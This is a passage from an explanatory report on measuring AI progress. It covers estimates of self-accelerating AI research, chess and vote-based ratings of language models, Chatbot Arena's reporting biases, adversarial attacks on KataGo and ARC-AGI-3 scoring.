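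Epoch AI measured each Stockfish improvement by the extra compute that would have added the same number of rating points. This avoids the dispute between Elo and ExpElo, because a gain of 50 points and a 33% gain in playing strength are the same improvement and correspond to the same increase in compute. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran on proposed changes.

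The estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The 95% range runs from about 0.54 to 1.12, so r could be above 1. Epoch AI treats the result as weak evidence against an explosion, provided AI research resembles work on chess engines.

Even an r of 0.83 would allow much faster growth than Felten's equation gives. If λ is 1, β is about 1.2, and each tenfold increase in efficiency lowers the growth rate by a little over a third. Efficiency then grows roughly as the fifth power of time, so doubling the elapsed time multiplies efficiency by about 30. Under T log T, efficiency would slightly more than double.

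The estimate depends heavily on how many rating points a doubling of compute is worth. *Estimating Idea Production* explains that when effort and efficiency both grow steadily, the estimate of r is mainly the ratio of their growth rates. If each doubling were worth half as many points as Epoch AI assumed, the same rating gains would equal twice as many doublings, and r would be about 1.7. For this conversion, Epoch AI cites speedup tests from the Stockfish project that are too old to describe the current engine.

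The number of tests would also matter if AI took over the research, because better ideas do not let a fixed set of computers play more test games. Epoch AI acknowledges that its simple model overstates the case for an intelligence explosion if progress needs experiments as well as thinking. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore treats research effort as a combination of compute and cognitive labour. If neither can easily replace the other, a shortage of compute limits progress no matter how many artificial researchers are available.

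Evidence from other software is less precise. Epoch AI's middle estimates of r were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, but each came from a single average growth rate. For the whole United States economy, it estimated r at only about 0.25. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports estimates both above and below 1 for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and describes the data on research inputs and outputs as very imperfect.

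### Measuring the feedback in AI research

Researchers can now look for this feedback in AI development. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation organisation METR and eight colleagues estimate whether current AI systems speed up AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more people or computers. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

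| Quantity | Rough value |
|---|---|
| Growth rate of software efficiency divided by growth rate of research effort | 1 |
| Percentage gain in capability from 1% more efficiency | 6.5 |
| Percentage gain in research effort from 1% more capability | 0.09 |

The first value is 1 because they estimate that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, and treat capability as the exponential of that index. With these values, each extra index point would have to raise research productivity by about 15% to sustain an acceleration. They roughly estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. The product is then 0.59, below the threshold, though they think the feedback has been getting stronger.

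Like a chess rating, the index rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so someone could repeat the argument about whether to exponentiate it. The choice makes no difference here, because a scale that makes the second number larger makes the third smaller by the same factor, so the product stays the same. Felten and his critics could also have avoided their disagreement over units by asking how much a gain in capability increases the next gain.

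The 15% threshold depends on very uncertain estimates of how fast software efficiency and research effort grow. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that overall software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the first number would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7.3%, below their estimate of 9%. But they have no data on how much compute companies use to run AI systems for research, and if research effort has grown faster than they assume, the threshold would be higher.

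Direct reports suggest that AI is becoming more useful, but they are hard to convert into this third number. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gave a figure of about four times. Another source the researchers cite found that the code merged per engineer each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. None of these figures measures how much additional research would result from one more point of capability.

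An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a system involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, overall efficiency would only double, and further progress would depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary accelerations because AI will probably help more with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, than with designing new kinds of model.

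## How to rate language models by games and by votes

The programs in the previous sections were built or trained to play particular games. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns to produce text, and people use it for anything from writing code to answering letters. To compare models by a single number, some researchers make them play games against each other or against chess engines. Others ask people to vote for the better of two models' answers and treat each vote as the result of a game. Both groups usually convert the results to ratings with a version of the formula Zermelo used for chess players.

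### Game Arena

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena with chess in 2025. The launch included a knockout exhibition, but Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that the official ranking came from a separate contest in which every model played every other. OpenAI's o3 won the exhibition, and Grok 4 was runner-up. Chessdom reports that the organisers put o3's human-equivalent rating at 1686 and Grok 4's at 1395.

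*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the current rules. Before each move, the model receives the position in a standard text code and the moves played so far. It gets no list of legal moves and cannot use an engine or any other tool. After an illegal move, it gets three more tries, with no explanation of what was wrong, and loses the game if all three fail. Each pair of models plays 40 games, 20 with each colour. The organisers fit Bradley-Terry ratings to all the results, count each draw as half a win, and set the lowest model's rating to zero.

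The latest full standings cover models available in February 2026:

| Model | Game Arena chess rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 |
| o3 | 1009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 |
| Grok 4 | 773 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 |

DeepSeek V3.2, the only other model in the contest, must be the one rated zero. A rating of 1325 therefore means 1325 points above DeepSeek V3.2 and is not comparable to a human rating of 1325. To link the ratings roughly to other scales, the organisers also have the models play Stockfish at several reduced skill levels. They warn that this link is less reliable for models outside the range of those levels.

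The 28-point gap between the two Gemini models could easily be luck. If they drew no games, their 40 direct games give a margin of error of 108 points, and their games against the other models reduce it only to about 85. The 1,325-point gap depends on the assumption that smaller gaps between the models in the middle can be added together. At that distance, DeepSeek V3.2 would score about one point in 2,050 games, so 40 direct games are almost no help in measuring the gap.

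*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the addition of poker and Werewolf in February 2026. The poker contest uses two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, where the luck of the deal can hide differences in skill. To reduce this effect, the organisers deal each sequence of 100 hands twice and swap the players' cards the second time. Each pair of models plays 20,000 hands. The score is the average amount won per 100 hands, so winning a large pot counts for more than a small one.

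Werewolf is a conversation game for eight players, two of whom are secretly werewolves. The other six, including two with special powers, try to identify the werewolves and vote them out. A model's win rate would depend on the luck of its role and teammates as well as its skill, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimate each model's contribution in each role from about 31,000 games. Kelly reports that the two Gemini models led this ranking too.

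### Placing a model on a chess scale

A model needs opponents of known strength to get a rating comparable with a chess player's. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) first checked which models could finish a game at all by having each play 30 games against an opponent that chose its moves at random. Models without special training in step-by-step reasoning won 0.7% of these games on average. The random player rarely checkmated them, but they lost 72% of their games because they kept giving illegal moves or other invalid answers, or never settled on a move. Reasoning models won 45% of their games and lost 24% for the same reasons.

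The strongest reasoning models then played Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable skill. Its lowest level is equivalent to a rating of about 250 on the website Chess.com, and each further level adds about 125. The researchers treated these ratings as fixed and looked for the rating at which each model's expected total score equals its actual total score.

Suppose a model plays 30 games against each of three levels of an engine, rated 250, 500 and 750, and scores 28, 22.5 and 13 points. A player rated 700 would expect to score 27.9, 22.8 and 12.9, which add up to almost the same total, so the model's rating is about 700. The margin of error after these 90 games is about 89 points. It does not include any error in the engine's ratings, which would also shift the model's rating.

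The best result was 758, for o3 with its reasoning effort set to low. Other tests have given the same model very different ratings:

| Test | o3's rating | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Chess (low reasoning effort) | 758 | Chess.com, through Dragon 1 |
| ChessBenchLLM | 1334 | Lichess Classical |
| Game Arena, 2025 | 1686 | Estimated human rating |
| Game Arena, 2026 | 1009 | Lowest model set to 0 |

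The tests differ in their scales, instructions and reasoning settings, so nobody can say from these figures how much each difference contributes.

The most recent engine-based ratings come from ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an independent list. In mid-November 2026 it included these models:

| Model (reasoning effort) | Rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 |
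| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (high) | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (medium) | 2025 | 1902 to 2148 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 |

The site estimates that these ratings correspond to FIDE ratings from about 1650 to 2130, stronger than an average club player but well below an international master. The ranges overlap so much that the order of the models is uncertain. Still, Gemini models lead this list too, which makes it less likely that they lead Game Arena only because Google runs it.

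Newer models do not always have higher ratings. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that does no separate reasoning, is rated 1643 after 118 games, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, is rated 1587 at high reasoning effort. The difference is within the margin of error, but most models released between them are rated much lower than either.

### Illegal moves, prompts and thinking time

ChessBenchLLM gives a player that moves at random a fixed rating of 400. It rates GPT-4 at 6 and GPT-3.5 Turbo at −500, both below the random player. This is probably because they make illegal moves. A model gets one retry after an illegal move and forfeits the game if the retry is also illegal. The random player always moves legally, while GPT-4's first answer is legal 87% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo's only 48%. Among the lowest-rated models, the rating mostly measures how well a model follows the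 rules.

The number of retries greatly affects how often such models forfeit. If 90% of a model's answers are legal and its errors are independent, it gets through a 40-move game without forfeiting less than 2% of the time with no retries, 67% with one, and 99.6% with Game Arena's three. Extra retries probably help less in practice, because a model that has lost track of a piece may repeat the mistake. They matter little for the top-ranked models, whose first answers are usually legal over 99% of the time.

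Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) report a rating of 1788 for a model they trained on complete chess games, but the model was allowed ten attempts at an answer, so its rating is not comparable with one from a test that allows only one or two.

Kolasani and colleagues tested how much the instructions and available information matter. In their usual setup, the model sends one command to see the board, another to list the legal moves and a third to make its move. They changed this setup for two models at low reasoning effort and had them play 30 games against the random player each time. The figures in brackets show each score as a rating lead over the random player.

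| Arrangement | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 61.7% (+83) | 73.3% (+176) |
| Board and legal moves already in the prompt | 71.7% (+161) | 96.7% (+585) |
| Board written as a line of text code | 63.3% (+95) | 95.0% (+512) |
| No list of legal moves | 36.7% (−95) | 86.7% (+325) |
| Earlier moves included | 75.0% (+191) | 76.7% (+207) |

For o4-mini, putting the information in the prompt added about 400 points without any change to the model. The exact figure is unreliable because the score is so lopsided, but the change in score is too large to plausibly be luck. Removing the list of legal moves hurt Grok 3 Mini and seemed to help o4-mini, though 30 games are too few to confirm the improvement. No single correction could convert ratings from one arrangement to another for every model.

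Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text a model generates before it answers, can matter even more. On ChessBenchLLM, Gemini 3 Flash Preview is rated 328 at minimal effort, 649 at low, 1866 at medium and 1755 at high. Gemini 3 Pro Preview is rated 623 at medium and 1963 at high. A rating that omits the setting could therefore be wrong by more than 1,000 points. The gains eventually level off. GPT-5.6 Sol rises from 1225 at low effort to 1507 at medium and 1587 at high, then falls to 1495 at the highest setting, a drop well within the margin of error.

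More reasoning also increases the risk of running out of time. Kolasani and colleagues found that OpenAI's models timed out more often at higher reasoning effort. They discarded timed-out games against the random player but kept those against the engine, to imitate real use. A slow server could lower a model's rating even if the model would have found a good move.

Access to tools can make a rating meaningless as a measure of the model. A language model that could consult Stockfish could reach Stockfish's rating just by copying its moves. Game Arena prevents this by banning tools, but the distinction between model and tool is harder to maintain when a chess program is part of the model.

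### What Queen's rating describes

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes such a system, called Queen, built at Princeton. Queen combines a small language model, SmolLM3, with a neural network from the chess engine Lc0. The chess network processes the position, and connecting layers pass its internal calculations to the language model, which writes an explanation and chooses a move.

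The researchers first trained the connecting layers with questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check. They then trained the system on explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol. In seven further rounds, the system analysed the positions after its candidate moves, and another language model merged these analyses into an explanation of the original position. The researchers used Stockfish to remove explanations that led to worse moves, and trained the system on the rest. The system's rating rose from 1782 to 2697.

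The final rating comes from 32 games, four against each of eight engines rated from 1978 to 2865 on a Lichess scale. If no games were drawn, the margin of error is about 160 points, which is enough to include both the median grandmaster's Lichess blitz rating (2730) and the median international master's (2560). An error of that size could also explain the rating's drop from 2539 to 2434 after the fifth round.

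Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) compares Queen's rating with two others from the paper, 2987 for the chess network alone and 514 for the language model without it. It overstates the effect of removing the network, which it puts at 2,183 points. Bhaskar and colleagues tested the language model without the network before the seven rounds of improvement, when the complete system was rated 1782, so the relevant difference would be at most 1,268 points.

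Even that figure, 514, has little meaning because it is not a measured strength. The paper gives the same number, with the same asterisk, to another model that lost all 32 of its games. When a player loses every game, no finite rating fits the results best. Losing all 32 games is compatible with almost any rating below 1800, because the opponents were so strong that a player rated 1600 would do so about a third of the time, and one rated 1782 about 6% of the time (ignoring draws).

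A test on 1,000 chess puzzles gives clearer evidence that the network matters. At the same early stage, the complete Queen system avoided a serious mistake on its first move 73.9% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the version without the chess network. The figure was 1.3% for a version that kept the network but skipped the questions that taught the system to use it. Queen therefore needs both the network's knowledge of chess and the training that lets the language model use it.

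If the 2987 rating is right, Queen would score only about 16% against its own chess network. But Queen does not simply copy the network. In positions with at least five nearly equal moves, it chose a move other than the network's first choice 54% of the time. This shows some independence but not extra skill, since the alternatives were almost as good.

The 2697 is a fair rating for the complete system, but it is not evidence that a small language model has learned grandmaster chess from text. Comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 2071 means comparing a system that contains a chess network with one that presumably does not. The 2071 is also uncertain, because the same model at the same reasoning effort has only 1587 on ChessBenchLLM. A constant offset between the scales cannot explain this disagreement, because Gemini 3.1 Pro has nearly equal ratings in the two tests, 2201 and 2178.

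Game results also cannot show whether Queen's explanations are any good. An explanation has no objective result like checkmate, so someone has to judge it. Bhaskar and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to score the explanations from 1 to 5. Queen's scored 2.76 for their use of chess concepts, and GPT-5.6 Sol's own scored 3.61, the highest mark of all.

### When a vote replaces a win

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. It opened in 2023 and became the best-known ranking of its kind. It was later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. As *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes, a user types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models, and chooses the more helpful one or declares a tie. The site treats each vote as a game between the two models and fits Bradley-Terry strengths to all the votes.

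On the usual 400-point scale, a model rated 100 points above another should receive 64% of the votes, with each tie counted as half a vote. For example, it might win 44% of the comparisons, tie 40% and lose 16%. The lead reflects how often voters prefer the model's answers, not how many are correct or how much better they are. A small advantage that every voter notices produces a larger lead than a big advantage that few voters can recognise.

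The lead also depends on what people ask. Suppose model A wins 90% of the votes on hard questions, which would give it a lead of 382 points. If only one question in five is hard and the votes split evenly on the rest, A gets 58% of all votes and leads by 56 points. In chess, a stronger opponent sets harder problems, but two models on Chatbot Arena never respond to each other, so the users alone determine how hard the test is.

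Checkmate wins a chess game, and anyone with the record of the game can confirm it. A vote records one person's preference, and another person could reasonably prefer the other answer. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues criticise votes for this reason and because voters may favour long or flattering answers. A chess contest between language models still includes arbitrary choices, such as the number of retries, but its organisers can state them in advance and apply them to every game.

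Votes have the advantage of covering the open-ended requests people use these models for. The result of a chess game is little direct evidence of which model writes a better letter.

### Correcting for style

Chatbot Arena's organisers published a post on separating style from substance in 2024, which *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) cites. The general method is to include features such as the length and formatting of the answers in the rating formula. With length alone, the gap between models A and B becomes

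D = RA − RB + w × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)

Fitting the ratings and the weight w together gives an estimate of how often voters would choose A if both answers were equally long. Suppose A leads by 100 points but usually writes longer answers, and the fit attributes 60 of those points to length. A's corrected lead is then 40 points, so A would be expected to get 56% of the votes instead of 64%.

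This correction can remove too much. A longer answer may win because it includes a necessary step, and the fit cannot separate this effect from a preference for length alone. The correction can also miss features that nobody measures, such as flattery. The corrected and uncorrected ratings measure different things, and a user who likes well-formatted answers may prefer the uncorrected rating.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

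*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the ranking gave a few large companies unfair advantages. The researchers examined two million comparisons involving 243 models. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and they began the study after noticing that one Cohere model appeared in few comparisons.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticizes private testing on Chatbot Arena. Some developers could test several unpublished versions of a model and reveal only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. In the paper's simulations, choosing the best of ten versions raised the score by about 100 points.

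Luck alone would not usually produce a gain of 100 points. If ten versions were equally good and each received 3,000 votes without ties, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the highest would be about 10 points too high on average. A gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65, so most of it would have to come from real differences in how much voters liked the versions. Choosing the most popular version is then a legitimate way to improve a product, provided the developer releases that version. Singh and colleagues point out that the site did not guarantee that developers would do so.

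LMArena replied that all developers were welcome to submit models, and that it was not treating developers unfairly if one chose to test more models than others. This is a reasonable defence of private testing if every developer knew about the option, but Singh and colleagues say that not all did. Equal access would also not remove the bias from publishing only the best score, since it would only let every developer benefit from that bias.

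Access to Arena's data may affect ratings more than luck does. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received about 30%. Developers can use this data to train models for the kinds of questions Arena's users ask. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a gain of about 200 rating points against a fixed opponent. The experiment does not show how much any company gained on Arena itself, or whether the model also improved on other kinds of questions.

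The site also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to users, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ratings if users' questions change, because a retired model keeps its score from older questions while newer models answer different ones. If too few models appear in both periods, the votes don't connect older and newer models well enough to compare them. Separate pools of chess players present the same problem.

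Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently, limit how many private versions a developer can test at once (to three, for example), choose models for comparison more evenly, and announce every model it removes. Publishing every score would let readers see how many attempts a developer needed. Developers could still train their models on the preferences of the site's voters, though, and a rating based on those same voters cannot show whether the models have also become more useful to anyone else.

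## How to test whether a rating measures general intelligence

General intelligence means ability across a wide range of tasks, including tasks that nobody prepared the system for. A high game rating by itself shows only that a program plays those games well. It is evidence of general intelligence only if programs with higher ratings also tend to do better across that wider range of tasks, which researchers can test.

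### The case for chess

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first artificial intelligence programs, argued in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958) that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Chess has too many lines of play to examine them all, so a good player has to decide which are worth considering. They expected a program that could do this to reason in the same way as people do on other hard problems. Prost likewise describes a game of chess as a mixture of calculation, spatial visualisation, memory and long-term planning, which makes a rating a simple measure of a performance that draws on several abilities.

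John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", compared chess to the fruit fly, an analogy he credited to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod. Geneticists study fruit flies because they are cheap and breed quickly, and much of what geneticists learn from them applies to other animals. In his 1997 review *AI as Sport*, McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed much as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated since 1910 on breeding fruit flies for racing. His comparison supports studying how programs play chess, but a rating measures only how often they win.

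Newell, Shaw and Simon's inference also assumed that a machine could not play chess well without humanlike selective thinking. Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by examining 200 million positions a second. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber recall in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) that most commentators then decided that chess takes no intelligence after all. They call this a moving goalpost, because people tend to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. They may be right about the commentators, but Deep Blue did remove the main reason to expect a strong chess program to be good at anything else.

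Some researchers still use the word "intelligence" for a measure based on one game. *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail, 2022) proposes a "Game Intelligence" score that rises with a player's results and the opponent's rating, and falls with the size of the player's mistakes, as judged by an engine. The human average is set at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, as in an IQ test. In world championship games, Carlsen scores 161 and the first champion, Wilhelm Steinitz, scores 143. The best version of Stockfish in the data scores 178. These scores may describe chess skill well, but treating them as IQs would require evidence from outside chess.

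### Whether chess skill predicts other abilities

Such evidence exists for people. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne et al., 2016) combined 19 studies with about 1,800 participants in total. The average correlation between chess skill and cognitive ability was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was about the same for reasoning on unfamiliar problems, short-term memory, processing speed and acquired knowledge.

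Squaring the correlation of 0.24 shows that chess skill accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. If a person is one standard deviation better than average at chess, our best guess is that their IQ is 0.24 standard deviations, or 3.6 points, above average. Chess skill and IQ are related, but so weakly that a chess rating is a poor substitute for an intelligence test.

The correlation between chess skill and reasoning on unfamiliar problems is even weaker among the people whose ratings are most reliable. It was 0.32 in samples of unranked players but 0.14 among ranked ones, and 0.32 among young players but 0.11 among adults. Part of the difference could arise because people who find chess very hard may give it up before they get a rating. Years of practice could explain more of it. Either way, the correlation depends on which players the researchers compare.

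There is even less reason to expect the correlation to hold for machines. People use the same brain for chess as for everything else, so a better memory or quicker reasoning may help them in both. Stockfish's developers built its search and evaluation for chess, and a 94-point rise in its rating over three versions did not enable it to translate a letter or play draughts. The human studies also include nobody rated near 3900, so applying their results to engines would extend a weak trend far outside its range.

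The question is more open for language models, because the same network plays chess and answers other questions. But the ratings in the previous section give reason to doubt that chess skill tracks general intelligence. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, has about the same chess rating as GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, and Queen owes its high rating to a network from a chess engine. A researcher would need to know how a model acquired its chess skill before using its rating to predict anything else.

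### A superhuman program that loses to a weak one

Even within a single game, a rating describes results against the opponents in the pool, so a program with a very high rating can still lose to an opponent outside it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to create such an opponent for KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program.

Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones that used more search. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and during its search it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could feed any position into the network but had no access to the network's internal values.

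A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary won on a technicality by tricking KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

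They then trained another adversary against the corrected program, and it found a weakness in the play itself. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

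The table shows the results against the original KataGo, without the added passing rule. A visit is one pass of the search down its tree of moves. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human player.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Equivalent rating lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% | No finite estimate |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 623 |
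| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 263 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 164 |

A rating list based only on the adversary's wins against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, would place the adversary hundreds of points above KataGo, even though amateurs beat it. KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, so no set of four ratings can predict all these results.

Between the second and fourth rows, each doubling of search helped KataGo by very roughly 40 points. But KataGo still lost most of its games at ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on a powerful home computer.

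Wang and colleagues see a conflict between their results and the spinning-top theory of Czarnecki and colleagues, which holds that cycles become rare as play improves. The conflict is only partial, because the adversary is weak. Cycles could still be rare among strong programs even if a weak specialist can beat one of them.

Other Go programs share the weakness, and humans can exploit it too. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent.

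This result is more relevant to general intelligence than an ordinary gap in Go knowledge would be, because KataGo keeps falling into a trap that people can easily see how to avoid. A person who had lost to it once would probably be more careful in the next game, but KataGo does not learn between games. The test is arguably unfair, since training the adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and nobody can play thousands of games against a frozen copy of a grandmaster to look for blind spots. A similar search might find a strange way to beat any human.

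### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with these rings. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits per move.

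Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough defences would work. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had practised on many more ring positions. They also ran nine rounds in which a new adversary found an attack and KataGo trained against it. To see whether the weakness came from the network's design, they replaced the type of neural network that most Go programs use with a transformer, the type behind language models.

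| Defence | Defender's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries in the table used some form of the ring attack. *Beyond the Board* reports a lower win rate for the first, 27%, when KataGo had 65,536 visits, so the defences did make attacks harder. The transformer result is slightly less surprising because that program was weaker. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes it as just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

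Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version. An adversary could get KataGo to give away two stones, then use a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recapturing. The adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, but did less well against deeper search.

In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. But each defence worked mainly against the versions of the attack that KataGo had already faced, although the differences between versions hardly matter to a human player. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. Training only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions, so it can learn a rule for judging groups that works in ordinary games but fails for groups that form a ring.

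Training to fix KataGo's blind spots was still under way in 2025, according to *Extra Networks*, a page on the project's website. The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates do not show how vulnerable the current version is.

In ordinary play, KataGo remains stronger than any person. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Before the match, he said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible (International Business Times, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*). Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Shin won the deciding game by concentrating on territory rather than complicated fighting. Afterwards, he said he was still not confident he could consistently beat KataGo with two stones.

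Three games are far too few for a reliable rating. Still, the best player in the world accepted two stones from KataGo, while a much weaker player who knew the earlier attack gave it nine. The versions and conditions were different, so the eleven-stone difference is not an exact measure, but it does show that a single rating may be a poor predictor of results against an opponent with a new idea.

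### Skill that a developer can buy

In 1953, Alan Turing distinguished between playing well and learning to play. Prost quotes Turing's list of questions about chess machines, in which the ability to follow the rules comes before the ability to improve from game to game through experience. A rating measures how well a program plays after training, but not how it became that good.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, based a theory on this distinction in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by supplying enough training data or building in enough knowledge. Skill reached this way doesn't show how well the system can handle anything new. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used general abilities to learn it, but the same skill in a machine may reflect the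 general abilities of its programmers.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In a simplified form, his measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)]

Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge both reach a rating of 2000, one after 200 practice games and the other after 20 million. They rank equally on a rating list, but the first scores much higher on Chollet's measure. By the same reasoning, playing a single game well cannot demonstrate intelligence unless it requires learning new skills along the way.

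Chollet's full definition uses quantities that nobody can calculate exactly, including the amount of information in a system's built-in knowledge. It also leaves out a fact that matters to many forecasters, which is that skill works equally well on the task itself whether the developers supplied it or the system learned it. Stockfish beats every human regardless of how its developers made it so strong. A forecaster who wants to know when machines will do a particular job can reasonably measure skill at that job. Chollet's objection applies when someone uses that skill to predict performance on tasks the developers did not prepare for.

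### Learning new games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 puts this idea into practice. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. The test is a series of small video games on a grid, with no instructions or stated goal. A system has to try actions, work out what they do, discover how to win and apply what it has learned to harder levels. People can solve all of the games. The foundation keeps the games it uses for verified scores private to make them harder to prepare for.

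The score also depends on how efficiently the system plays, so a program cannot score well by trying everything until something works. Under the rule published at launch, the human baseline number of actions for a level is divided by the number the system takes, and the result is squared. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline to finish a level therefore gets 1% for that level.

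Scores rose quickly. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives the best leading model at the time of release a score of 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, the foundation reports two scores for the model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The scores differ because the model was run with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game and controls what information it receives. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for models from all developers. The higher score comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the text it can draw on at any moment. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare the model with others.

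Which score better describes the model's ability to learn depends on what those features do. If they are general tools for keeping track of a long task, like a notebook, it would be odd to test a learner without them. If OpenAI adapted them to this kind of game, they are partly the built-in knowledge that Chollet wants to count against a system. The scores don't show which is true, but the gap of 37 percentage points does show that the result depends on both the model and its harness. Similarly, o4-mini's chess results improved greatly when its prompt included the board.

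A system could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by matching the baseline on most levels and failing the rest. Finishing almost every game with slightly more actions than people need would be better evidence of general learning than complete success in some games and failure in others.

The scores show that some current systems can learn unfamiliar games, but not how much preparation went into that ability. A developer who cannot see the test games can still train a model on thousands of similar ones, which would make it better at learning games of this type. The foundation says it does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has human-level general intelligence. Because the model scored 99.9%, the test can barely distinguish it from a better learner, at least with that harness.

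### Averaging over every possible environment

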